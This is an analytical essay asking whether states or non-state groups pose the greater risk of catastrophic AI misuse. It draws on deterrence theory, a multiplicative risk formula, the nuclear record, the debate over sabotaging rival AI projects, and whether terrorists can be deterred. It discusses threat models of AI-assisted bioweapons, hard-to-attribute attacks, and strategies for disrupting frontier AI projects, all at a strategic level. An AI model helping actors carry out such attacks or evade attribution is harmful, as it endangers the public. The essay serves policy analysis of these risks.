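# Catastrophic misuse of AI by non-state groups and by states: which is the greater risk

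## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause mass death, the failure of essential systems or the lasting loss of political freedom. Examples would include a terrorist group making a pathogen with step-by-step help from an AI model, or a government using AI to watch its citizens so closely that no opposition could form. The word "deliberate" excludes accidents and AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Some writers use a broader definition. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers any catastrophe that comes from human decisions about AI, including wars that break out because automated military systems miscalculate.

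People who work on catastrophic misuse of AI disagree about whether states or non-state groups pose the greater risk, and the disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Keeping dangerous AI models away from the public does little to stop a government that trains its own. The threat of retaliation may deter a government but have no effect on a cult.

### What the claim is

The clearest published argument for worrying especially about non-state groups is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers can each threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, and they expect this threat to constrain what the others intend. Because "rogue actors are less predictable", they think nobody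 can rely on shaping terrorists' intentions. They propose limiting terrorists' capabilities instead, by keeping advanced chips, the files of powerful models and weapons-related answers out of their hands. In a post accompanying the paper, Hendrycks wrote that powerful nations can deter each other but that non-state actors cannot be robustly deterred.

The paper counts both "terrorist groups and small pariah states" as "rogue actors", so its categories do not separate states from non-state groups. It lists rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI as separate threats to national security, but does not rank terrorists above governments overall. It also warns that AI surveillance might sustain an unshakeable totalitarian regime. The paper comes closest to a ranking when it discusses open release. It argues, without giving a figure, that publishing the files of a model able to help make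 weapons of mass destruction might be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists and other hostile non-state actors are "far more likely to create bioweapons".

The familiar argument conflates whether non-state groups are less restrained than governments with whether they are the greater danger. Even if they are clearly less restrained, they may not be the greater danger.

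Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, attacked the capital of its members' own country, so fear of the consequences evidently did not stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll at 13 people killed and over 5,000 injured. A nuclear-armed government that went for generations without firing a weapon would be far more restrained, but if its caution failed once, millions might die. Whether that makes the government the greater danger depends on how often such caution fails and on what follows when it does, and the cult's recklessness is not evidence of either. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse than Aum did. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the group can do, and it needs evidence other than the group's recklessness.

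### Actors, restraint and deterrence

A state actor is a government, its armed forces and intelligence services, or anyone working under its orders. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's orders, such as a terrorist group, cult, criminal gang or lone attacker. A government employee who acts without orders is therefore a non-state actor. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher in a US Army laboratory, as the apparent organiser of the 2001 anthrax attacks. On that account Ivins was a non-state actor, although he gained his expertise working for the government. North Korea is a state actor, even though the phrase "small pariah state" fits it.

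A proxy is a non-state group that a government arms, funds or directs. In one of Martin's scenarios, a hacker collective backed by a rogue state attacks an enemy's financial system, and the damage spreads to hospitals and defence. Such a group has its own members and grudges, but some of its resources come from a government that has something to lose. The closer the government's direction comes to giving orders, the more sensible it is to treat the group as part of the state.

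Restraint means not using a harmful capability one has, whether from fear, interest, law or moral belief, so fear of retaliation is only one source of it. A government may avoid biological weapons because they are clumsy and hard to aim, even if nobody threatens to retaliate. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, quotes a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security to this effect. Some of the same drawbacks may deter private attackers. Amodei, who thinks the danger from them is serious, grants that a biological attack could infect the attacker, has little appeal for people with military-style fantasies, and requires months of patience that most disturbed individuals lack.

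The words "one has" in that definition make any comparison difficult, because restraint is visible only in those who have the means. A government that holds a weapon for decades without using it has shown restraint, but a loner who lacked the means to release a plague has not shown restraint by never releasing one. Few non-state groups have ever had the means for mass killing, so their reputation for recklessness comes largely from their statements and their use of lesser weapons. This is real evidence, but it is more limited than the evidence about governments.

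Deterrence means trying to make someone else show restraint. Deterrence by punishment aims to prevent an attack by threatening penalties that outweigh the gain, while deterrence by denial aims to make an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by hardening the power grid or stockpiling protective equipment. Attribution means finding out who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. Only deterrence by punishment depends on attribution, because a hardened grid works even if the attacker is never identified.

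This dependence weakens the contrast between deterrable states and undeterrable groups. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, and that an adversary who expects to stay hidden may be more tempted to strike. This applies to governments as well as non-state groups. An attacker can also mislead investigators. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a 2026 collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Kyle Chan describes a non-state attacker who disguises an attack as the work of another country, and proposes a US-China hotline to sort out such a case before the two governments escalate.

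The last term is uplift, the increase in what an actor can do with AI compared with the same actor without it. Chan uses a narrower term, "malicious uplift", for the amplification of non-state actors' harmful capabilities. That suits his subject but would bias a comparison with states, because governments gain from AI too. Measuring uplift requires a baseline for each actor, such as how far a trained weapons scientist or an amateur would have got without AI.

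### The formula

For each kind of actor, the dispute comes down to five factors:

Expected yearly harm = N × w × c × s × H

| Factor | Meaning | What mainly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| N | The number of actors of that kind | Politics, recruitment, the forming and breaking up of groups |
| w | The chance that one of them is willing to attack in a given year | Deterrence by punishment |
| c | The share of the willing who are capable of it | AI, and controls on AI models and materials |
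| s | The chance that an attack succeeds once begun | Deterrence by denial |
| H | The harm if it succeeds | The weapon, the target, the speed of the response |

"Expected" here means the statistical average over many possible years, most of which may contain no attack. H is also an average, taken over successful attacks, so a rare and enormous disaster can account for most of it.

Because the factors multiply, a comparison between two kinds of actor is a product of ratios. Write n for non-state actors and g for governments. Non-state actors are the greater danger only if

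(N_n / N_g) × (w_n / w_g) × (c_n / c_g) × (s_n / s_g) × (H_n / H_g) > 1.

The claim about restraint is that w_n / w_g is above one, perhaps far above. It does not cover the other four ratios. There are many more potential private attackers than governments, which raises the product, but governments have laboratories, armies and money, which lowers it through c, s and H. The dispute is about which effect is stronger and how fast AI is changing the balance.

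This way of analysing risk predates the AI debate. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a 2005 study of how the US Department of Homeland Security might divide money among cities, breaks risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences, and measures it as expected annual consequences. A person or organisation counts as a threat only with both the intent and the capability to do damage, which corresponds to w and c together. Vulnerability is the chance of damage given an attack, which is close to s, and consequences are H. In written testimony three years later, RAND said explicitly that terrorism risk exists only where someone has both the capability and the intent to attack, the target is vulnerable, and the result would matter.

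A more similar method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of actors carrying out a type of attack, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every necessary step succeeds, and the damage. They estimate these first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers with a model of a given ability, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. Their count of actors includes only those who already attack, so it combines willingness and ability in a single number. That is adequate for judging cyber risk, but this report needs to separate the two because arguments about deterrence concern willingness (w) and arguments about AI mostly concern ability (c). The drawback of the five-factor version is that it assumes at most one attempt per actor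 per year, which fits a slowly prepared biological attack better than a ransomware gang.

"Mostly" also needs qualifying. SaferAI's companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes a higher chance of success per attack, a larger volume of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. These gains raise s, the number of attempts and H. AI can also raise w if easy tools tempt people who would not otherwise have tried, or if attackers expect to stay anonymous. The simplification holds best for the case that worries people most, an unskilled person who wants to make a weapon but does not know how.

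That case also shows why c has to be the share of the *willing* who are capable. Amodei argues that ability and motive may pull against each other. Someone trained well enough to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a steady temperament, and so has little reason to want mass death. In symbols,

P(willing and capable) = P(willing) × P(capable, given willing),

and if Amodei is right, the second term on the right has until now been smaller than the share of capable people in the population at large. Anyone who multiplied the two population-wide shares would overstate the danger from individuals without AI. The same reasoning makes AI more alarming, though, because it would lift the people at the bottom of the ability scale, where he thinks the malice is. The number of expert virologists could stay the same while c rose steeply.

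Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, attacked the three-factor version of this type of formula, which was then used for protecting American infrastructure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that the main fault is that a simple product leaves out correlations between the factors, which can reverse the order in which it ranks risks. Conditioning c on willingness deals with one such correlation, but others remain. For example, a government with a good intelligence service will tend to attack when and where it expects to succeed, so its w and its s rise together, and a defender who estimates them separately will get the product wrong. Brown and Cox add that attackers often know things analysts do not, and that a published estimate of where they will strike can prove wrong because they read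 it and strike elsewhere.

These objections count strongly against using the product to rank American cities for grants, but less against using it to find out what two people disagree about. Even then, a small difference between two totals would prove nothing. Deaths, a wrecked power system and a permanent dictatorship also have no common unit, so any H that covers all of them includes a judgement about their relative weight, which better data would not remove. RAND treats such value judgements as a source of uncertainty separate from error in the estimates.

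### Rival answers

Those who see non-state groups as the greater danger emphasize high w and fast-rising c. Zheng Lefeng, in the Brookings collection, comes close to this view in calling such groups the "most unpredictable" variable in AI security. Those who see states as the greater danger emphasize H. Martin ranks war as the biggest threat, using scores he describes as intuitive, and Amodei thinks the use of AI to seize or hold power, probably by large and established actors, deserves substantially more worry than destruction by individuals and small groups. A third view is that the division between states and non-state groups is misleading. Qi Haotian, also in the Brookings collection, argues that models, data, skilled people and cloud services move back and forth between governments and private hands, and that the worst risks arise where regulation of these networks is patchy.

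## How deterrence restrains states

The argument that states are safer custodians of AI than terrorists rests mostly on states' fear of retaliation. Cold War strategists worked out how that fear restrains governments. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Schelling began by distinguishing brute force from coercion. An army can repel an invasion with strength alone, but to discourage one it relies on its power to hurt, which works only on an opponent who "has something to lose".

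According to Schelling, a country making a deterrent threat has to know what its opponent treasures, and the opponent has to know which act will bring the punishment. The opponent must also believe that holding back will avert it, since someone who will be killed either way has no reason to comply. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that the hardest part is communicating one's own intentions. For example, some of the French doubted that American troops would defend France, though nobody doubted that those troops would defend California.

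### The deterrence condition

The political scientist Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, an essay from the winter of 1982–83, put the theory as a comparison between the expected value of an act and the expected punishment for it. The punishment depends on how much it would hurt and how likely it seems. An attacker may escape either because nobody identifies it or because the victim decides not to respond, so it helps to split the likelihood in two. A state then holds back when

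p × B < a × r × C

On the left, p is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is the gain if it does. On the right, a is the chance of attribution, r is the chance that the victim retaliates once it knows who attacked, and C is the cost of that retaliation. B and C are in the same units, and every quantity is the attacker's own estimate, which may be badly wrong.

Suppose a government is considering secretly releasing a pathogen in a rival country. It is sure the attack would succeed and values the gain at 10. It expects the rival to trace the release with probability 0.9 and, if it does, to retaliate with probability 0.8, causing a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, which is much larger than the gain, so the government holds back. Now suppose its agents can make the release look like a natural outbreak, which lowers the probability of being traced to 0.1. The expected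 loss falls to 8, less than the gain, so the government goes ahead, even though the rival is as strong and as resolute as before.

The break-even chance of attribution is a = (p × B) / (r × C), which is 10/80, or 12.5%. Deterrence can therefore work even when attribution is doubtful, provided the punishment is severe. Secrecy matters most when the punishment is mild. If the worst the government feared was sanctions costing 20, it would hold back only if it put the chance of attribution above 62.5%.

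Jervis's historical cases show how the estimates go wrong. Japan's leaders had no doubt in 1941 that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war and then a settlement, so their C was far too low. They also thought that doing nothing would cost them much of the position they had built up in Asia. To include that pressure, write L for a loss that the state expects if it does nothing and that a successful attack would avert. The condition becomes

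p × (B + L) < a × r × C

With L = 65, the invented government compares 75 with 72 and attacks, even though it expects its rival to trace the release. Jervis thought that countries defending the status quo often see such an opponent as tempted by gain when it sees itself as cornered.

Mistakes can also produce unplanned restraint. In the 1930s British officials overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25 and believed, wrongly, that Germany had built its air force to destroy cities. They deterred themselves, in Jervis's phrase, far more than Hitler's air policy warranted. Such restraint can disappear when someone corrects the estimate.

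Deterrence theory takes the attacker's motives as given. Jervis (1979), in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, criticized it for this, for neglecting rewards, and for having unclear boundaries. A government might give up an attack because a rival offers it something better, but the right-hand side of the condition doesn't include such offers.

### What the nuclear record supports

No government has ever used a nuclear weapon against a country that could retaliate with one. The damage a nuclear war would do to both sides is a plausible reason. Theorists once expected an even balance of power to keep the peace, but, as Zagare recounts, evidence accumulated that both world wars were fought between sides of roughly equal strength. Some theorists then revised their explanation to include how destructive a war would be. In their view, two evenly matched countries may still fight, but they are much less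 likely to if a war would destroy them both.

High cost restrains an attacker only if the victim's weapons survive the first blow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can fire, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the loss from making the attempt. Let I be 10 and D be 1,000. The prize needed to justify a strike rises from about 122 when π is 0.9 to more than 9,100 when π is 0.1. Submarines that an enemy cannot find keep π low, which is why nuclear powers spend so much on them.

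The record is too short to show how reliable this restraint is. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so two rival nuclear powers have coexisted for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the chance of avoiding it throughout would still have been 46%. Even a yearly risk of 3.8% would have left about a 5% chance of 77 years without nuclear war. The absence of nuclear war makes a yearly risk of one in ten very hard to believe, but it is consistent with both one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. It also does not show that deterrence prevented war. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and general contentment with the postwar order would have kept the great powers at peace without nuclear weapons.

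Several near misses had little to do with whether either side thought an attack was worthwhile. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

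Scott Sagan collected cases like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. A wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Deterrence theory assumes a rational leader who compares costs with gains, but Sagan argued that large organisations operate the weapons. These organisations follow routines that may not fit the situation, protect their own interests and hide their errors. Extra safety devices add more parts that can fail in combination. War could therefore begin without any leader deciding that it was worth it.

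Kenneth Waltz, Sagan's opponent in a long debate, answered that leaders need not be especially rational, because the prospect of nuclear destruction makes almost anyone careful. That seems right about deliberate attacks, which matter most for misuse. His argument is weaker for false alarms, because keeping weapons ready to fire makes retaliation credible but also leaves less time to find out that a warning is wrong.

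AI could make this problem worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a system raises r, but it gives an officer like Petrov no chance to intervene. Some analysts also fear that AI will find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's view that countermeasures could keep these weapons hidden even from a superintelligent system, but they add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to launch in a crisis.

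### Why small attacks continue

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what later became known as the stability-instability paradox. The surer two rivals are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer each may feel in starting a smaller conflict. This is because r, the chance that the victim carries out the punishment, is lower for smaller attacks. A government might well answer the destruction of a city with nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone believes it would risk its own destruction over a border raid. Suppose a raid is sure to succeed and brings a gain of 2, the victim is certain to identify the raiders, and the punishment is still 100. If the chance of that punishment is one in a hundred, the expected loss is only 1 and the raid goes ahead. The victim can threaten a raid in return, which is more believable but does much less harm.

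Schelling saw that states might be tempted to escape this problem by threatening total war over every infraction. Such a threat would have worked if Soviet leaders had believed it, but "it is hard to make it believed". The clearest case came in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, when Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to recover the heights, and hundreds of soldiers died. Yet India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line, and neither country used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear deterrence failed to prevent the fighting, though it may have limited it.

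State hacking follows a similar pattern. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber operations in general but have had more success with specific attacks in specific contexts. A government is therefore likely to use AI against foreign rivals first for theft, disruption and propaganda, because it expects only modest punishment for them. If it gets away with many small attacks, it may then misjudge how much its rival will tolerate.

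### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI development. They fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might disarm its rivals, including of their nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the AI race as one in which the country that comes second has nothing left to retaliate with, unlike a nuclear standoff, where each side can wait and survive.

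Hendrycks and colleagues describe a mutual threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that is meant to work before any country gets that far ahead. A threatened power would begin with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues stress one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. If every government expects sabotage at that point, none has much reason to attempt a recursion.

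Sabotaging the project is deterrence by denial, since it lowers p without changing C. Deterring a state this way is difficult because B is so large. Suppose a government values world dominance at 1,000 and the project costs it 50. Sabotage that cuts the chance of success from 80% to 20% still leaves an expected gain of 200 before costs. The saboteurs would have to push the chance below 5% to make the attempt not worth its cost.

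*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that states could deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. If an enemy corrupts a training run, its developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' projects without stopping either. To deter a government that sees its survival at stake, a rival would probably have to threaten a wider war, which would be deterrence by punishment and carry a much greater danger of escalation.

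MIRI also objects that no clear line separates ordinary AI research from a bid for dominance. A country could advance in small steps, none of which would justify a strike. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but a government would already need those rights to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that rivals will find each other's progress harder to observe than the plan assumes. The worry about small steps now looks well founded. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, suggest that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible in the work of coding agents, so a government may find no obvious date when the process began.

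Another weakness is that nuclear deterrence also protects data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, as they might, their threat to attack American data centres would not be credible. This objection is hard to answer, because the more confident one is that nuclear weapons restrain states, the less one should expect a state to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

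In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics were holding MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation, when it is a form of pre-emption, closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a government even if nobody can identify the saboteur. Nor does it need exact red lines. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested that limit by taking down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a government determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. They hope only to hold off the most dangerous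 projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

The reply is convincing on attribution and fairly convincing on red lines, but less so on escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that tension comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is true, but it does not make a strike on an American or Chinese data centre any safer to order. Pre-emption also means attacking a state that has not attacked first, so a world that relied on it would contain a good deal of state violence.

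In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later put rough odds on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He estimated a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he put the chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. The chance of all three is about 25%. Delaney presents these numbers as his own judgements, but they imply much less confidence than most people place in nuclear deterrence.

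Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would deter governments only from building a dominant AI, not from misusing the AI they already have. A government that used an existing model to help design a pathogen, or to prepare an attack on a rival's water supply, would not trigger a response under MAIM. People who claim that states can deter one another over AI but that terrorists cannot be deterred tend to confuse deterring the development of AI with deterring its use. Lonergan separates the two and thinks deterring use is more feasible if a state ties its threats to particular acts. These would be threats of the older kind, and whether they worked would depend on a, r and C.

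### When a state is not restrained

A government that can hide its role has much less to fear. Secrecy protected the Soviet biological weapons programme for years, and it protects much state hacking today. AI may make hiding easier, since Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced systems to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods of operation. In the invented example, deterrence failed once the chance of attribution fell below one in eight. A real government planning mass killing should probably assume a higher chance of being identified than it would for a minor intrusion, because the victims and their allies would go on investigating for decades, but its leaders may not think that far ahead.

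Restraint is also weak where the victim cannot retaliate. The United States, the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, did so in August 1945, when no other country had them. A small state without such weapons can rely on a powerful ally to deter attacks, but an attacker will question whether the ally would accept destruction on its behalf, as the French questioned whether the Americans would. A government's own citizens usually have no such ally, so the threat of foreign retaliation offers them little protection against repression.

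Punishment is also less of a deterrent to leaders who expect to fall anyway, because it adds less to the losses they already expect. Suppose the leaders in the example think it 90% likely that they will lose everything whatever they do. The expected loss from an openly traceable attack falls from 72 to 7.2, less than the gain of 10, and they attack. Deterrence may fail sooner with rulers who care little about what happens to their people. Jervis observed that nobody could have coerced Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, by threatening to destroy his cities. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, wanted American strategy to threaten the Soviet leaders' instruments of power as well as their population. Such a threat may deter rulers who expect to stay in office, but it has little effect on those who have already lost most of their power.

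Leaders in that position still need other people to carry out their orders. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, bridges and railways. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and many local officials expected to go on living in the country afterwards, and they obstructed the order.

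## Whether terrorists and other non-state groups can be deterred

Scholars have argued since 2001 about whether terrorists can be deterred, and most of those who have studied it closely think that most groups can be, though not all. Many strategists think instead that terrorists start out with nothing an enemy can usefully threaten, as was true of Hitler in March 1945. President George W. Bush took this view in 2006, when he told army cadets that terrorists "have no borders to protect, or capital to defend" and so cannot be deterred.

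### Why punishment may fail

Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, collected the sceptics' arguments before answering them. A terrorist group has no "return address", so a government has no obvious target to bomb. Its members hide among innocent people. Some are willing to die, like the Chechens who seized a Moscow theatre in 2002 and announced that they were keener on dying than their hostages were on living.

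These arguments mostly concern C, the cost of retaliation in the deterrence condition (p × B < a × r × C). Suppose a group is as sure of success as the government in the earlier example, values success at the same 10, and faces the same chances of being traced and punished. But the group has no cities or industry, and its members half expect to die anyway, so C is 5 instead of 100. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6, well below the gain, so the group attacks. Tracing attacks more reliably would not deter it, because even certain retaliation would have a cost of only 5.

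Some groups may want retaliation. Air strikes that kill bystanders bring in recruits, and an invasion can turn a small conspiracy into a popular war. For such a group, a more credible threat makes attacking more attractive. If retaliation is worth 5 to the group, C becomes −5 and the threat adds 3.6 to the value of attacking.

It is unclear whether al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 with this in mind. *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), a later article by Wilner, cites the view that al-Qaeda expected only a limited American response. Abu al-Walid al-Masri, an al-Qaeda theorist, afterwards called Osama bin Laden a "catastrophic leader" for causing the destruction of the Taliban's Islamic emirate in Afghanistan. If there was a plan to draw the Americans in, some of the people around bin Laden evidently did not agree with it.

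Schelling's condition that a group must be able to avoid punishment by holding back is also hard to meet here. The United States had vowed to destroy al-Qaeda, so it could hardly offer to leave the group alone if the attacks stopped. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, lists this among its reasons for calling deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. It also points out that terrorism gives group members status and a way of life, and that followers may kill a leader who urges restraint.

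### The replies

In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) argued that deterrence requires only that opponents respond to costs and benefits to some degree, not that they be perfectly rational. Terrorist groups generally meet that standard. They choose tactics that work, and they drop allies and principles when it suits them. A bomber may want to die, but a big attack also needs financiers, suppliers and recruiters, many of whom want to stay alive and keep their money.

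It is also easier to deter people from starting a plot than from finishing one. At the outset, the group in the example might think its plan has only a 10% chance of success, which makes the expected gain 1. A 25% chance of detection would cancel that gain (0.25 × 0.8 × 5 = 1). On the morning of the attack, with the chance of success at 90%, even certain detection would not deter the group. This ought to matter for biological weapons, which take a long time to prepare, if somebody is watching the early steps.

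Trager and Zagorcheva's most original argument is that a government can deter even people who do not mind dying by threatening the cause they care intensely about. The US State Department listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations in 2005, and the vast majority cared mainly about some local conflict in which the United States could intervene or stay out. If defeat in that conflict counts as a loss of 50 for a group, its expected loss rises from 3.6 to 36.

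Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines and had opened its camps to al-Qaeda and the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiah. After 2001 the United States threatened to put the MILF on its terrorist list and to withhold $30 million in aid from the MILF's region, while the Philippine government kept negotiating about autonomy. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah operatives, and later gave the army intelligence on other militants. The two governments used force against Abu Sayyaf, a kidnapping group in the same region. They killed several hundred members, but the leadership survived and the bombings continued.

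The MILF signed a final peace agreement in 2014, which fits the argument, but this is one case, and Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that peace talks had begun years before the American threats. The MILF was also giving up some allies, which is much easier than giving up a weapon.

Later events gave less support to their example from Lebanon. The armed movement Hezbollah agreed in 1996 not to attack targets inside Israel, and when they wrote, they thought the agreement was generally holding. In July 2006, months after their article appeared, a Hezbollah raid across the border started a war. Wilner argued that Israel's bombardment in that war kept Hezbollah from joining the Gaza fighting of 2008–09. Hezbollah opened fire again in October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel. Threats seem to restrain groups like this for some years at a time, but these cases provide little evidence about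 weapons of mass destruction.

A democracy will also go only so far in raising C. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that threats harsh enough to deter members of terrorist networks would require a brutality incompatible with American ideals. After the 2001 attacks, the National Academies panel behind *Discouraging Terrorism* decided it would be irresponsible to list what terrorists value, along with matching threats to destroy it.

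### Deterrence by denial

If better defences cut the chance of success in the first example from certainty to 0.3, the expected gain falls from 10 to 3. That is less than the expected loss of 3.6, so the group holds back even though its fear of punishment hasn't increased. Davis and Jenkins found that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. Someone willing to die in a successful attack may be unwilling to die at a checkpoint before reaching the target. During the Palestinian uprising of 2000–05, Israel put guards and barriers around buses, cafés and shops, and bombers increasingly blew themselves up away from their targets. Wilner credits these defences with an eventual fall in the number of suicide attacks.

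Yet al-Qaeda and its affiliates kept plotting against aircraft, which are among the best-protected targets, in 2006, 2009 and 2010. Wilner's explanation is that even a failed plot attracts attention. If a failure is worth F to the group, its expected gain is

p × B + (1 − p) × F

With p at 0.3 and F at 4, the gain is 3 + 2.8 = 5.8, which makes the attack worthwhile again. F may be high for biological weapons because people find them frightening. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, far fewer than many bombs have, but they disrupted much of the federal government.

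Defences can also divert an attack to an easier target. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were easier targets than embassies in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva count this as a partial success, since it protected targets that al-Qaeda valued more. The argument does not apply to a contagious disease, which could start in a badly defended country and spread to better defended ones.

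If an attacker ignores every downside of an attack, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Defences cannot deter such a person, but they may still stop the attack.

Scholars disagree partly about what counts as deterrence. Wilner includes attacks on a group's religious or political legitimacy, while Davis and Jenkins recommend many of the same measures but call them "influence". If deterrence covers everything that might change a terrorist's mind, it is fairly easy to show that terrorists can be deterred. On the narrower definitions used here, punishment does seem weak against a group's most committed members, as the sceptics argue, but they seem wrong to extend this to the organisation around them. The evidence is thin on both sides. NSI (2024) describes the research on deterring terrorism as small compared with the work on deterrence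 in general, and attacks that never happened are hard to study because they leave few traces.

### The need for an audience

Brian Jenkins, who later co-wrote the RAND study, argued in 1975 that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than many deaths, because too much killing would disgust the public they hoped to win over. Schelling made a related argument about nuclear weapons in his 2005 Nobel lecture. He said any group able to build a bomb would include skilled people who had spent months together with little to discuss except what to do with it. He expected them to conclude that the best use of the bomb was to gain influence without exploding it.

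Some evidence suggests that terrorist groups depend on public support and try to protect it. In 2005 Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, organised bombings in Amman that killed about 60 people, mostly Muslims. Residents of his home town called for his death. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, also rebuked him for the brutality of his campaign in Iraq, which was losing al-Qaeda the Muslim support it relied on. By 2008, according to Wilner, al-Qaeda was spending half its airtime defending its own legitimacy.

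Wilner also sees signs of self-restraint in a statement by a leader of the Palestinian group Hamas that using poison was contrary to Islamic teaching, and in Zawahiri's decision to call off a cyanide attack in New York. The Hamas example is fair, but the other is much less reassuring. Zawahiri reportedly cancelled the attack because it was not impressive enough and might embarrass al-Qaeda, which would be no reason to cancel a more destructive one.

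Jenkins later thought that newer terrorists had lost much of the older groups' restraint. Al-Qaeda's public statements partly support this view. Bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. On 8 November 2001 he told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent" and might use them if America used such weapons first. He was probably bluffing about the nuclear weapons. Peter Bergen, who recounts the interview in CTC Sentinel (2026), thinks bin Laden's earlier claim to have material for a nuclear bomb was almost certainly false.

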